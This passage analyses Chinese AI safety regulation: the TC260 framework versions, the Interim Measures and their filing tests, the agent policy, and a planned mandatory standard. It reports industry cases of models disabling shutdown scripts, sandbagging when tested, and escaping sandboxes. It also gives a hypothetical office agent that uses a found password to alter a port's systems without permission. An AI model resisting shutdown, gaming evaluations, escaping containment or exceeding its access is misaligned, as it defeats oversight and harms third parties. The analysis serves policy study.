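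Version 1.0 had no comparable entry. Its entries on cyberattacks describe people using AI to attack other people, whereas the new entry describes cyberattack damage that results from a loss of control. A common defence is less effective against this risk, because a developer that screens its customers for criminals will not catch an agent that carries out an attack while working for a customer who only wanted a report.

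### Models that mislead their testers

The most concrete passage on loss of control in version 3.0 is an entry on model behaviour that departs from expectations. TC260 wrote that, to complete a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation and get around safeguards. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

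A box below the entry describes three kinds of cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after being ordered to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. A third group, trying to raise their test scores, found weaknesses in their isolated environment, broke out and intruded into real systems outside. The third description closely matches the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the box does not name any model or company, so readers cannot tell which cases came from contrived experiments and which from ordinary work.

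OhmyNews lists the material on cheating in evaluations and refusing shutdown among the elements that became prominent in version 3.0. TC260 classed these behaviours as inherent risks, alongside invented facts and weak defences against malicious prompts. That makes deception a defect of the model, and developers are the ones who can fix such defects.

Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks probably comes from this classification. Both words are category names in the English contents page of version 3.0, where "secondary" is another word for "derivative", and Guo Jiakun used the same pair the day after the release. Rebecca Arcesati saw in the phrase a possible hint at flaws in a model's design. If Xi did take it from the classification, it is weaker evidence for her reading than it first appears, because the inherent category also includes biased training data and interrupted chip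 supplies. But the phrase does cover runaway AI, since the drafters give escape from human control as an example of a derivative risk.

The second kind of case is the most troubling for anyone who relies on testing, because if a model can recognise a test and underperform, a good safety result may not mean that it is safe. TC260 concedes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to control and interrupt a system.

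### The principles for trustworthy AI

Version 1.0 had four governance principles, covering openness to innovation, quick responses to risk, the combination of technical and managerial measures, and international cooperation. Human control appeared much further down in the document, in the guidelines for users in key sectors such as government departments and critical infrastructure. These users were to make sure that AI products worked under human authorisation and remained "subject to human control".

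Version 2.0 turned this instruction for certain customers into a general principle. It added a fifth item to the list, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, the appendix opens with human control, the principle that people should keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. It also covers value alignment, or making a system behave in line with human values.

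The fifth principle in version 3.0 specifically mentions agents whose behaviour gets out of control. It also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI always under human control. Xi had listed the same four measures two months earlier, in the same order and for the same two purposes, so the wording of this principle, at least, closely follows the leadership's.

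The framework's text now mentions human survival. In the first principle of version 3.0, TC260 promises timely measures against risks to citizens' rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development". The equivalent sentence in version 1.0 listed only the first three. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing explained the fifth principle of version 2.0 as a guard against runaway risks to human survival and development.

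Some of the other principles have little to do with technology. OhmyNews reports that the appendix on trustworthy AI in version 3.0 includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These are demands on other governments, and no developer could train a model to meet them. The commentary also notes that the framework lists foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, but version 1.0 already did so, and the entry therefore does not show that the drafters' priorities have changed.

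### Countermeasures that a company could carry out

Version 1.0 ends with a table that matches each risk to its countermeasures, but the entries for extreme risks are thin. For AI that becomes uncontrollable, the only technical measure it lists is efficient emergency management for AI systems in key sectors. That could help an electricity company whose AI system misbehaves, but it would not stop a model from copying itself out of a developer's laboratory.

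The entry on cyberattacks is even odder because the matching measure protects the model from tampering to keep its outputs reliable. This does not stop an attacker from asking the model for malicious code. AI Safety in China concluded at the time that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at frontier risks.

Weapons were the exception. TC260 asked developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, and to get better at tracing what customers use their systems for. A company can do both by filtering its documents before training and, if it keeps the model on its own servers, by looking for suspicious requests and closing the accounts behind them.

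Sheehan and Singer list the exclusion of sensitive training data among the countermeasures in version 2.0, but it comes from version 1.0. Version 1.0 does not define "sensitive", so each company has to decide how much ordinary chemistry to exclude. The measure also does not address retrieval, the second route that version 2.0 describes. A model can still find a recipe in a document and explain it, even if it never learned the recipe in training.

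Version 2.0 also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit, and one-click control lets an operator stop it by hand. Companies already know how to build such switches for other software, but the shutdown cases in version 3.0 show that a script within the model's reach is not enough. The switch would have to run on separate equipment that the model cannot access, and the company would have to decide beforehand which readings count as extreme.

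Keeping the final decision with humans is also practical, at least for agents. A developer can make an agent wait for approval before it deletes a database or transfers money, and OhmyNews reports that the appendix on agents in version 3.0 calls for human approval of high-risk operations. Companies would need to limit how many actions require approval, because a person approving hundreds a day will soon stop reading the requests.

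Most of the advice to developers in version 1.0 concerns testing. They should test regularly, define the purpose and scope beforehand, use simulated environments, and write detailed reports with plans for improvement. They should also be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, although Geopolitechs cites this measure as an example of the greater detail in version 2.0. A competent software company could do all of this. The guidelines do not tell developers to test whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a network, or specify which results should stop a release.

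Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for model research and development, which take up about two pages of the Chinese text, compared with nine for the appendix on agents. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a general approach to testing in which assessments should run through the whole process and change as the technology does. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review them and make spot checks.

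For a frontier developer, the whole process would have to include training. Developers save copies of a model during training and can test each one for dangerous abilities instead of waiting for the finished product. This matters most for loss of control, because a model could escape from a laboratory before anyone has applied to register it as a public service. A company could start these tests immediately, on its own computers and without anyone's permission.

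Outside checks would be harder to arrange. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, says in the same report that China urgently needs routine specialist testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. If those tests are not yet routine, tests for deception or self-replication are unlikely to be routine either. Spot checks also require a legal power of inspection, which a guidance document cannot create.

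Other countermeasures only state an aim. In version 1.0, TC260 told developers to develop "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", but no developer has a method that reliably makes a highly capable model follow human intentions. Version 3.0 acknowledges part of the problem, saying that insufficient alignment during training can leave a model that has not absorbed its safety rules. Making AI more explainable and keeping it always under human control are similar aims. A company can work towards them, but neither it nor an inspector could say when it had done enough.

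### Innovation as the first priority

The statement of aims in version 3.0 makes promoting innovation the "first priority". The catastrophic risks appear a few lines later, and the fifth principle requires that AI always remain under human control. Version 1.0 also gave priority to innovation and, in the same list, called preventing risks the "starting point and ultimate goal". All three versions keep both commitments, but the risks they describe have become much more serious.

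The two are logically compatible, because a country can pursue innovation within a fixed limit, just as an airline can try to fly as many passengers as possible without flying an unsafe aircraft. But an airline has rules about when an aircraft must stay on the ground. For the limit on AI to work, someone would have to be able to tell when a model is close to escaping human control and have the authority to stop work on it.

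The drafters mainly want to match the measures to the size of the risk. In the China Daily interview, Wen Yuheng rejects any fixed balance between safety and innovation and wants the level of protection to depend on the specific risks that emerge. The framework also promotes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision and can make and correct mistakes. OhmyNews reports that sandbox participants are exempt from liability under certain conditions.

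This is a sensible way to regulate a medical chatbot or a delivery robot, where the authorities can withdraw a faulty product and compensate the victims. It suits extreme risks much less well, because a mistake may be impossible to correct. Version 3.0 asks in its preface whether AI might develop faster than humans can control, yet no heading in its chapters on countermeasures mentions slowing or pausing development. Without an agreed test for when a model is too dangerous to keep developing, a developer under commercial pressure can always decide that its own model is still under control.

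## What does Chinese law require of a frontier model today?

Chinese law places many duties on companies that offer chatbots to the public, but almost none depend on how capable the underlying model is. The most important text is the Interim Measures for generative AI, a departmental rule from 2023 that requires many chatbots to go through a review. A company could train a model that excels at breaking into computer networks and never face that review, as long as the Chinese public had no access to the model.

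### Algorithm and deep-synthesis rules

Current requirements build on two older sets of rules from the CAC and other departments. The algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, cover websites and apps that use algorithms to recommend, rank or generate content. Providers with influence over public opinion must register details of their algorithms within ten working days of starting the service. The deep-synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users' identities, label certain synthetic content and deal with illegal material.

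These rules affected language models even before the Interim Measures took effect. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023 the operator of a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services in China. The operator told developers that they lacked the necessary licences and pointed them to the deep-synthesis rules.

### The Interim Measures

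The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the Interim Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), jointly with six other departments, including the industry and police ministries. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public. Coverage does not depend on a model's size or abilities.

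A draft from April 2023 did not spell out the exemption. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) explain in *平衡与发展* that the drafters added it in response to public comments. They thought it would greatly reduce the burden on companies during model development.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means that people could use them to spread views or organise. The Cyberspace Administration of China had already used a similar test in its *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定* (2017), a rule on new features for online news. Under that rule, these attributes helped to determine how closely officials should examine a feature for risks from its content.

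Companies have filed even modest services, such as the voice assistant in Mercedes-Benz cars. The assistant runs on a ByteDance model and completed a filing in November 2025, according to *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies by the law firm JT&N. A specialised chemistry model sold to a few laboratories might not need a filing, although it could do far more harm.

Chinese authorities have two procedures for generative AI. A company that offers its own model to the public, or runs an open-source model that nobody has filed, normally goes through a full service filing, describing the model's origin, training data and safety measures. An app that only calls a filed model needs just a registration with the local cyberspace office. *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), a legal guide on Mondaq, reports that China had 868 filed services and 530 registered applications by 30 April 2026. The guide adds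 that no public rule sets a numerical limit on how much a company can retrain a filed model before the company needs its own filing.

Articles 7 and 8 of the Interim Measures cover how models are trained. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent or have another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take steps to make their data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. They must give data labelers clear rules and training, and check samples of their work. A company can comply with both articles and still train its model on lawfully obtained laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses.

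Article 14 comes closest to a rule on catastrophic misuse. A provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service must take measures such as warning the user or restricting or ending their access. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. This would apply if a provider caught someone using its chatbot to plan a nerve gas attack. But the duty begins only when the provider discovers the misuse, so it does not have to find out beforehand whether its model could help with such an attack.

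Regulators can inspect services under Article 19. The provider must then explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and give the necessary technical and data support. Inspectors could use this power to ask detailed questions about a frontier model. But the items a provider must explain do not include test results for dangerous capabilities, and the article does not specify whether "support" includes letting inspectors run their own tests.

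The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. The April draft included fines, but PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the drafters deleted them. Under Article 21, regulators use the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes to punish violations of the Measures. Where those statutes set no penalty for the violation, regulators can issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can suspend the service.

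Some of the fines in those statutes have gone up. Since January 2026, companies that neglect their security duties can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars) if the consequences are especially severe, according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million*. The people directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. Suspension is probably still the greater threat to the developer of a popular chatbot, but neither penalty gives a company a reason to run a test that no rule requires.

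Enforcement has become stricter. In April 2026 the CAC started a campaign against abuses in AI applications and made missing filings and registrations a priority. The Mondaq guide reports that in the first phase the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products for various violations. IT之家's *苹果中国区 App Store 开发者平台新增 AIGC 合规入口* (2026) reports that Apple now requires filing details and proof of a security assessment for new generative AI apps submitted to its Chinese store, and that existing apps have until 31 January 2027 to comply.

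### What the assessment tests

Companies prepare for filing by using a recommended standard, which covers 31 risks and a bank of 2,000 test questions. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), translated by CSET, describes the tests in detail.

The requirements begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a website or other source, the provider must check a random sample, and if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use that source. It must also filter all its data before training. Testers then check by hand at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must pass.

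The provider then tests the model's answers with a question bank that must cover all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of them. Two more banks of at least 500 questions each test whether the model refuses the questions it should refuse and answers those it should answer. The questions it should answer include ordinary ones about Chinese history, culture and the political system, because otherwise a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely sensitive.

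| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, leaks of trade secrets |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers, for example on medicine or finance |

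None of the 31 risks specifically concerns CBRN misuse, cyberattacks or loss of control, though a few, especially those on national security, harm to people's health and content that other laws prohibit, are broad enough to include dangerous answers. Each company can therefore decide whether to include questions about these dangers.

The 90 percent pass mark is poorly suited to extreme risks. If a chatbot makes a discriminatory remark in one answer out of ten, the provider can correct it in the next update. But an attacker can get usable instructions for making a pathogen by asking repeatedly, even if the chatbot gives them only once in ten attempts.

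Question banks are also a poor way to measure what an agent can do. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers usually give it tools and a practice network and see how far it gets. The standard does not require this. Its technical security measures mainly protect the model from theft and sabotage. For example, providers must look for backdoors, fix vulnerabilities in open-source components and separate the computers used for training from those used to serve customers. These precautions are sensible, but a developer could take all of them without learning whether the model itself would try to get around its restrictions.

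### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI. Under this article, the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" (translation by Cowhig, 2026, in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*).

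Article 20 adds no duty for developers because it assigns every task to the state. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which describes in general terms what the government will do. A developer that never assesses its model for dangerous capabilities does not violate Article 20, and the higher fines in the same revision apply to breaches of other articles.

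The CAC could still cite the clause as the legal basis it needs for a future rule on assessing AI risks. It is much less certain that such a general clause could support a requirement as demanding as a licence for powerful models.

### One model, five stages

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is training a new general-purpose model. In the third month, its engineers test a saved copy and find that it can discover unknown flaws in common server software and write working attack code. The company finishes training, uses the model internally, sells it to other businesses, opens a chatbot to the public and finally publishes the weights.

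| Stage | Do the Interim Measures apply? | Other binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No, unless the company offers the model to the public | Data and privacy laws, ethics review for some research |
| Use inside the company | No | Data and privacy laws, reporting of serious cyber incidents |
| Sale to business customers | Disputed | Data and privacy laws |
| Public chatbot in China | Yes | Algorithm, deep-synthesis and labelling rules, data and privacy laws |
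| Publication of the weights | Probably not | Export registration for some models |

**Training.** None of the AI rules above requires the company to tell regulators about the attack code or to stop training. The data duties in the Interim Measures apply only if the company later offers the model to the public. Regulators could then ask how it trained the model.

Chinese AI regulation generally applies only when a model is used to provide a public service, and ethics review is the main exception. China's trial measures on ethics in science and technology cover research itself, and in August 2025 MIIT and other departments published a more detailed draft for AI. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, the draft would require an additional expert review for some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems. The Hangzhou model might qualify if the company turned it into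 an agent. But the review criteria Mondaq mentions are bias, robustness and record-keeping, and a hacking tool could meet all three.

In November 2026, the National Data Administration published draft opinions that would clarify how companies may use data to train AI and ask them to prevent prohibited outputs, according to 經濟通, a Hong Kong financial news service. The draft deals mostly with data rights and liability.

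**Use inside the company.** The engineers now let the model write code and run experiments on the company's own servers. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts this use, and JT&N confirms that tools for a company's own staff generally fall outside the Measures, although laws on privacy, data and trade secrets still apply. This is a serious gap for a frontier model, because an agent with access to its developer's computers could cause a loss of control even if nobody outside the company uses it.

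If the agent escaped and caused a serious cyber incident, the company would have to report it. Under a CAC rule from September 2025, most network operators must notify the provincial cyberspace office within four hours of learning about a serious incident. That could help officials contain the damage, but the duty applies only after an incident has occurred.

**Sale to business customers.** The company sells a bank and a drug maker access to its model. The Interim Measures treat a company that offers a service through an API as a provider, but they do not define "the public". JT&N describes two interpretations of the term. The narrower one excludes a service for a few named business customers if they use it only internally and the provider strictly controls access. The broader one includes businesses in the public, so a company that sells a standard service to any firm that wants it needs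 to file.

The model's skill at hacking does not affect what these rules require of the bank. On the narrower interpretation, the bank's use would probably be exempt if only its staff could use the model. If the bank built the model into an app for account holders, the app would be a public service and the bank could have duties of its own.

If the company releases the model as a public chatbot, it clearly needs a security assessment and a filing. It has to prepare the question banks, document its training data, set up a complaints channel and label AI-generated content. If the chatbot answers questions about Chinese history acceptably and refuses to insult ethnic minorities, it could meet the standard even though the company never mentioned the attack code. After an important update, the company would have to assess the model again using the same list of risks.

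**Publication of the weights.** Finally, the company puts the weights online for anyone to download. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst and founder of Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that this may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. An article in the journal *Science*, which AI Safety in China summarises, goes further and describes Chinese regulation as exempting research and the open-sourcing of models. Its authors include employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek and the lead drafters of two expert proposals for an AI law. They also recommend more caution with frontier models because misuse could pose extreme risks.

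Someone who downloads the model and uses it to run a public chatbot in China would normally have to file the service with regulators, but a criminal who uses it privately to attack hospitals would ignore the requirement. Since 16 October 2026, the developer may also have to register before licensing the weights abroad, as JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered.

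### Could the filing process stop a dangerous model?

The title of an August 2026 article in the trade publication Compliance Week, *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, expresses an optimistic reading of these rules. On this reading, China already reviews models before release and could use the same process to stop one with dangerous capabilities.

There is a good case for using the filing process to test for extreme risks. Hundreds of services have completed filings, regulators act against companies that skip the process, and app stores help with enforcement. TC260 could add weapons and attack code to the standard's list of risks, and the CAC could then expect test results on them at filing. Neither step would necessarily require a new law. The tests would also fit the purposes in Article 1 of the Interim Measures, which include protecting national security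 and the public interest.

The CAC would also need people who can carry out such tests. Its 2017 rule on online news, which does not apply to chatbots in general, lets it commission outside organisations to do security assessments. A similar arrangement for frontier models could bring in laboratories with expertise in biology or hacking.

The process would still apply only to services for the public. In the Hangzhou example, better tests at filing might stop the chatbot from launching, but by then the engineers would have been using the model for months and the bank might already have it. The developer could also publish the weights without ever offering a chatbot.

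In the same Indian Express interview, Zhao compares the Chinese system with a proposal from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI laboratories with the same kind of access as employees. They would follow a model throughout its development and test whether it had crossed agreed risk thresholds, and certain dangerous capabilities would trigger checkpoints. Zhao points out that Chinese regulators can inspect training data, algorithms and risks before launch, but that current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role during development.

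An embedded evaluator could have examined the Hangzhou model in the third month, when the attack code first appeared. The company might then have tightened security or stopped training before its engineers connected the model to their own servers. Chinese officials would probably have first formally examined the model when the company filed its chatbot, and even then they would have needed to know what to ask.

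American law does not require embedded evaluators either, so the comparison is between binding Chinese rules and a proposal. Chinese regulators have an advantage because a company that offers a service to the public must cooperate with their inspections. An evaluator whom a laboratory invites in has much better access, but the laboratory can withdraw the invitation.

China could test public chatbots for extreme risks under its existing system. Extending that system to training and internal use would be much harder, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes them by design. The CAC and the other departments would have to change the Measures or write a new rule.

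## What do the agent rules and the planned standards add?

Chinese regulators have gone further on AI agents than on the models inside them. In May 2026 three departments published a national policy on agents, which does not bind companies. In June the state's standards office approved a project to write a mandatory safety standard for agents, due by about the end of 2027. The standard's title suggests that it will treat agents as products and leave the underlying models to other rules.

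### Why agents are easier to regulate

An agent acts through accounts, tools and network connections, and an engineer can list all of them. If a company gives an agent a browser and a payment card, it can cap the card, log every page the agent opens and cut the connection. An inspector can check whether those limits exist without knowing much about AI. Finding out what a frontier model could do in the wrong hands is far harder, since nobody can determine a model's abilities by looking at its parameters.

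The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) accompanied the May policy. In it, an official gave a similar reason for the policy, saying that agents' high autonomy and high permissions had led to risks such as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and out-of-control behaviour.

Officials had already gained some experience in handling agent risks when OpenClaw spread in early 2026. AI Safety in China reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued the first warning on 5 February, about certain versions of the software. The computer emergency team CNCERT later wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide that covers the agent from installation to removal, and an industry group ran security tests aimed at cloud providers.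 None of these measures required assessing the underlying model.

Many Chinese experts think similar limits would contain a runaway agent. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), they find American loss-of-control scenarios unrealistic because the scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, they argue, people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access or shut it down.

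The argument holds only while the limits work. Permissions are a good defence against an agent that makes mistakes, but a weaker one against a model that can find flaws in the software enforcing them. Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment that was supposed to contain it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape such environments and attack real systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026).

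### The May 2026 policy

The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* on 8 May. Ten of the 38 numbered paragraphs deal with security, while 19 describe uses the departments want to promote, from customer service to dispatching power on the grid. The policy carries out a State Council plan under which more than 70 percent of users should adopt agents, new smart devices and similar products by 2027.

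Its legal rank is low. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "implementation guidelines", and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls it "high-level opinions". The document sets no fines or deadlines for companies. Many of its sentences are calls to "develop", "study" or "explore" something, without specifying who should do so.

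Press reports can make the agent rules sound stricter than they are. Reuters wrote that the rules require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. In the Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism prints beside an English translation, the sentence is in a paragraph on software tools for building and running agents. It calls for tools, such as anomaly detection, that would improve these four abilities. It does not mention developers, and a company that built no such tools would not be breaking a rule.

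The four abilities are still a useful description of what an operator needs. Suppose an agent that answers customer emails starts copying the customer database to an unknown address. The operator has to notice the unusual traffic, pause the agent, cut off its access and restore whatever it changed. Researchers at Tianjin University have built a system called AIR that guides an agent through containment and recovery and writes new rules to prevent a repeat. AI Safety in China reports success rates above 90 percent in the researchers' tests. Even a successful recovery cannot take back data that the agent has already sent out.

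Paragraph 8 lists "loss of operational control", as Geopolitechs translates it, alongside poisoned data, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. The departments do not define the phrase. The other items are ordinary computer security problems, so it could cover an assistant that deletes the wrong folder as well as one that resists being shut down, which gives companies little help in deciding when to raise the alarm.

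Paragraph 6 is more specific. It divides decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user keeps the final say and the right to know what the agent decides by itself, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation. The departments did not assign any actual decisions to these groups. Geopolitechs lists some questions that companies will have to settle, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files or approve loans.

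This principle protects users more than other people. A fraudster who directs an agent against a bank has the final say over the attack. When a laboratory uses an agent on its own servers, the laboratory is the user and has the final say. Paragraph 10 separately calls for stronger management to keep people from using agents for automated attacks and fraud, but it sets no specific checks.

Paragraph 11 gives the best idea of how future regulation might work. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator would decide where companies may use agents, and regulate that use through filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies would mostly assess themselves, report information and follow the rules of the platforms they use. Because the paragraph tells officials to act in accordance with laws, regulations and standards, it gives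 them no new power to order a recall, and they need a basis for that elsewhere.

An agent's tier depends on where people use it and how much harm could follow. The policy does not mention the model's abilities, so an office assistant running on China's best hacking model would probably get the lighter treatment. In version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 proposes grading risks by level of intelligence as well as the setting and scale of use. That comes closer to what a rule for frontier models would need, but the framework is only guidance.

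### The mandatory standard

The mandatory standard, whose English title is "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application", has official approval, a drafting team and a schedule. It is the first of 29 projects in the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice dated 27 June that also covers products such as heated cigarettes, milling machines and electric wheelchairs.

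The CAC is responsible for the project and TC260 manages it. The drafters are the telecoms company China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT. They have 18 months, until late December 2027, to write the text, collect comments and complete a technical review. This is the longest period on the list. Companies may get more time to adapt after publication.

The notice also calls for an English version of the standard, the only translation it orders for any of the 29 standards. Foreign companies that offer agents in China would need one. The departments behind the May policy want China to help write international standards for agents, and an English version would help with that too. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

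The notice gives a title but no scope or requirements, though the legal effect is clearer. If the drafters require agents to log every action, an agent that doesn't keep such a log could not lawfully go on sale.

A 90-page report on agents that TC260 published in the spring of 2026 gives the best indication of what the standard will contain. It covers how agents perceive, plan, remember and act, and identifies 11 threats with measures against each. AI Safety in China found that the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But the measures also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If the drafters follow the report, the standard will probably cover permissions, security testing and some way to stop an agent.

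It is unclear whether the standard will apply to an agent that a laboratory builds only for its own researchers. The Standardization Law bans making or selling non-compliant products, so the standard could cover such an agent even if it is never sold. But the drafters could limit the standard to agents on the market. This may be their most important choice for loss of control, because the Interim Measures already exempt internal use.

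Companies are already selling agents. In 2023, according to Reuters, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures. This time the state is promoting widespread use before the binding rules exist, an approach Geopolitechs describes as "deploy first, govern along the way". The 70 percent target falls in the year the drafting period ends.

### Other standards for agents

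TC260 has had a separate working group on AI safety, called WG9, since March 2026. Before that, a group that also covered quantum computing handled most of TC260's AI safety work. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. His deputies come from CNCERT and CAICT, as well as from a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates information security.

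At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more immediate:

- classifying and grading AI applications by security risk
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human interaction
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information.

The list does not include tests for dangerous capabilities, although work on guardrails or agents could involve some. AI Safety in China expects the new group to speed up national standards. Its publisher, Concordia AI, has since joined WG9, so it knows the group well but is no longer a neutral observer.

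The 90-page report proposes eight new standards for agents, and TC260 wants to prioritize six of them over the next one to two years. The first is a basic security framework, and others cover testing, classifying agent applications, and security when agents connect to one another or work in groups. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that Chinese standard setters have also published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools.

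A separate series of eight GB/Z documents deals with connections between agents. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) reports that they cover identity codes, identity management, and how agents find each other and call tools. GB/Z marks technical guidance, which companies do not have to follow. Identity codes could help the victim of an attack find out whose agent was responsible. They would do little against a criminal who removes the code, or an agent that has learned to hide what it does.

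Framework 3.0 adds more detailed guidance, including an appendix on managing the risks of agents. TC260 divides these risks into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, errors or hijacking in planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Developers can use the appendix now to prepare for the mandatory standard, but the standard's drafters may not adopt the same measures.

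### How companies should respond to incidents

TC260 published practice guidelines for AI emergencies on 22 September 2025, before the agent policy existed. They are mainly for companies that provide AI services, and AI Safety in China summarises them in some detail. Before an emergency, a company should set up a response team, hold drills and monitor its model's inputs and outputs. During one, it should classify the incident, contain it and report it to regulators. Afterwards, it should investigate and update its plans.

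The guidelines cover three types of incidents. Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output, data incidents include leaks and poisoned training data, and cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overloading a service. Companies grade severity by the importance of the affected services or data, the loss to business and the harm to society.

| Level | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|
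| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | None given in AI Safety in China's summary |
| 4 | General | None given in AI Safety in China's summary |

An agent that attacks someone else does not clearly fit any of the three types. The examples of cyberattacks are attacks on an AI system, and the nearest content example is a model that shares hacking techniques. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines do not mention loss of control. The severity scale is easier to apply because it measures damage, so a company could rate the severity of an agent's attack even if it could not classify it.

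### An agent in the port's computer

In a hypothetical case, a freight company in Ningbo uses an office agent that a software firm built on a frontier model it rents from a developer in Hangzhou. An employee asks the agent why a container is late. The agent is allowed to read company email and browse the web, but nobody has given it access to the port's scheduling system. It finds an old password in an email, logs in and moves the container to the front of the queue. The change disrupts the crane schedule, and loading stops for six hours.

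| Instrument | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 policy (guidance) | Limits on what the agent may decide; self-assessment for office agents | Detecting and blocking improper actions | Recovery and, in key uses, traceable records |
| Mandatory standard (in preparation) | Probably permission limits and security tests | Probably a way to intervene | Not yet known |
| Framework 3.0 (guidance) | Plans for managing agent risks | Human approval of high-risk operations | Help in identifying the type of failure |
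| Emergency guidelines (guidance) | Response team and drills | Containment, for example by suspending the service | Investigation and improved plans |
| CAC incident rule (binding) | No duty to test the agent | Report within four hours of learning of a serious incident | Only the reporting duty concerns this example |

Before the incident, the software firm would probably have done its own assessment of the agent, because the May policy puts office work in the lighter tier. The best safeguard would have been a rule in the software that let the agent use only the passwords the company had given it. Requiring an employee's approval might also have worked, if the employee had seen that the agent was about to change another company's system. But an employee could easily have approved a request that read only "update container status."

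While the agent was inside the port's system, the port's staff would have been the first to notice a problem, but they had no way to switch the agent off. The password was genuine, so the login could have looked like an ordinary customer's. An identity code might have led the staff to the freight company, but only if the agent had shown one when it logged in.

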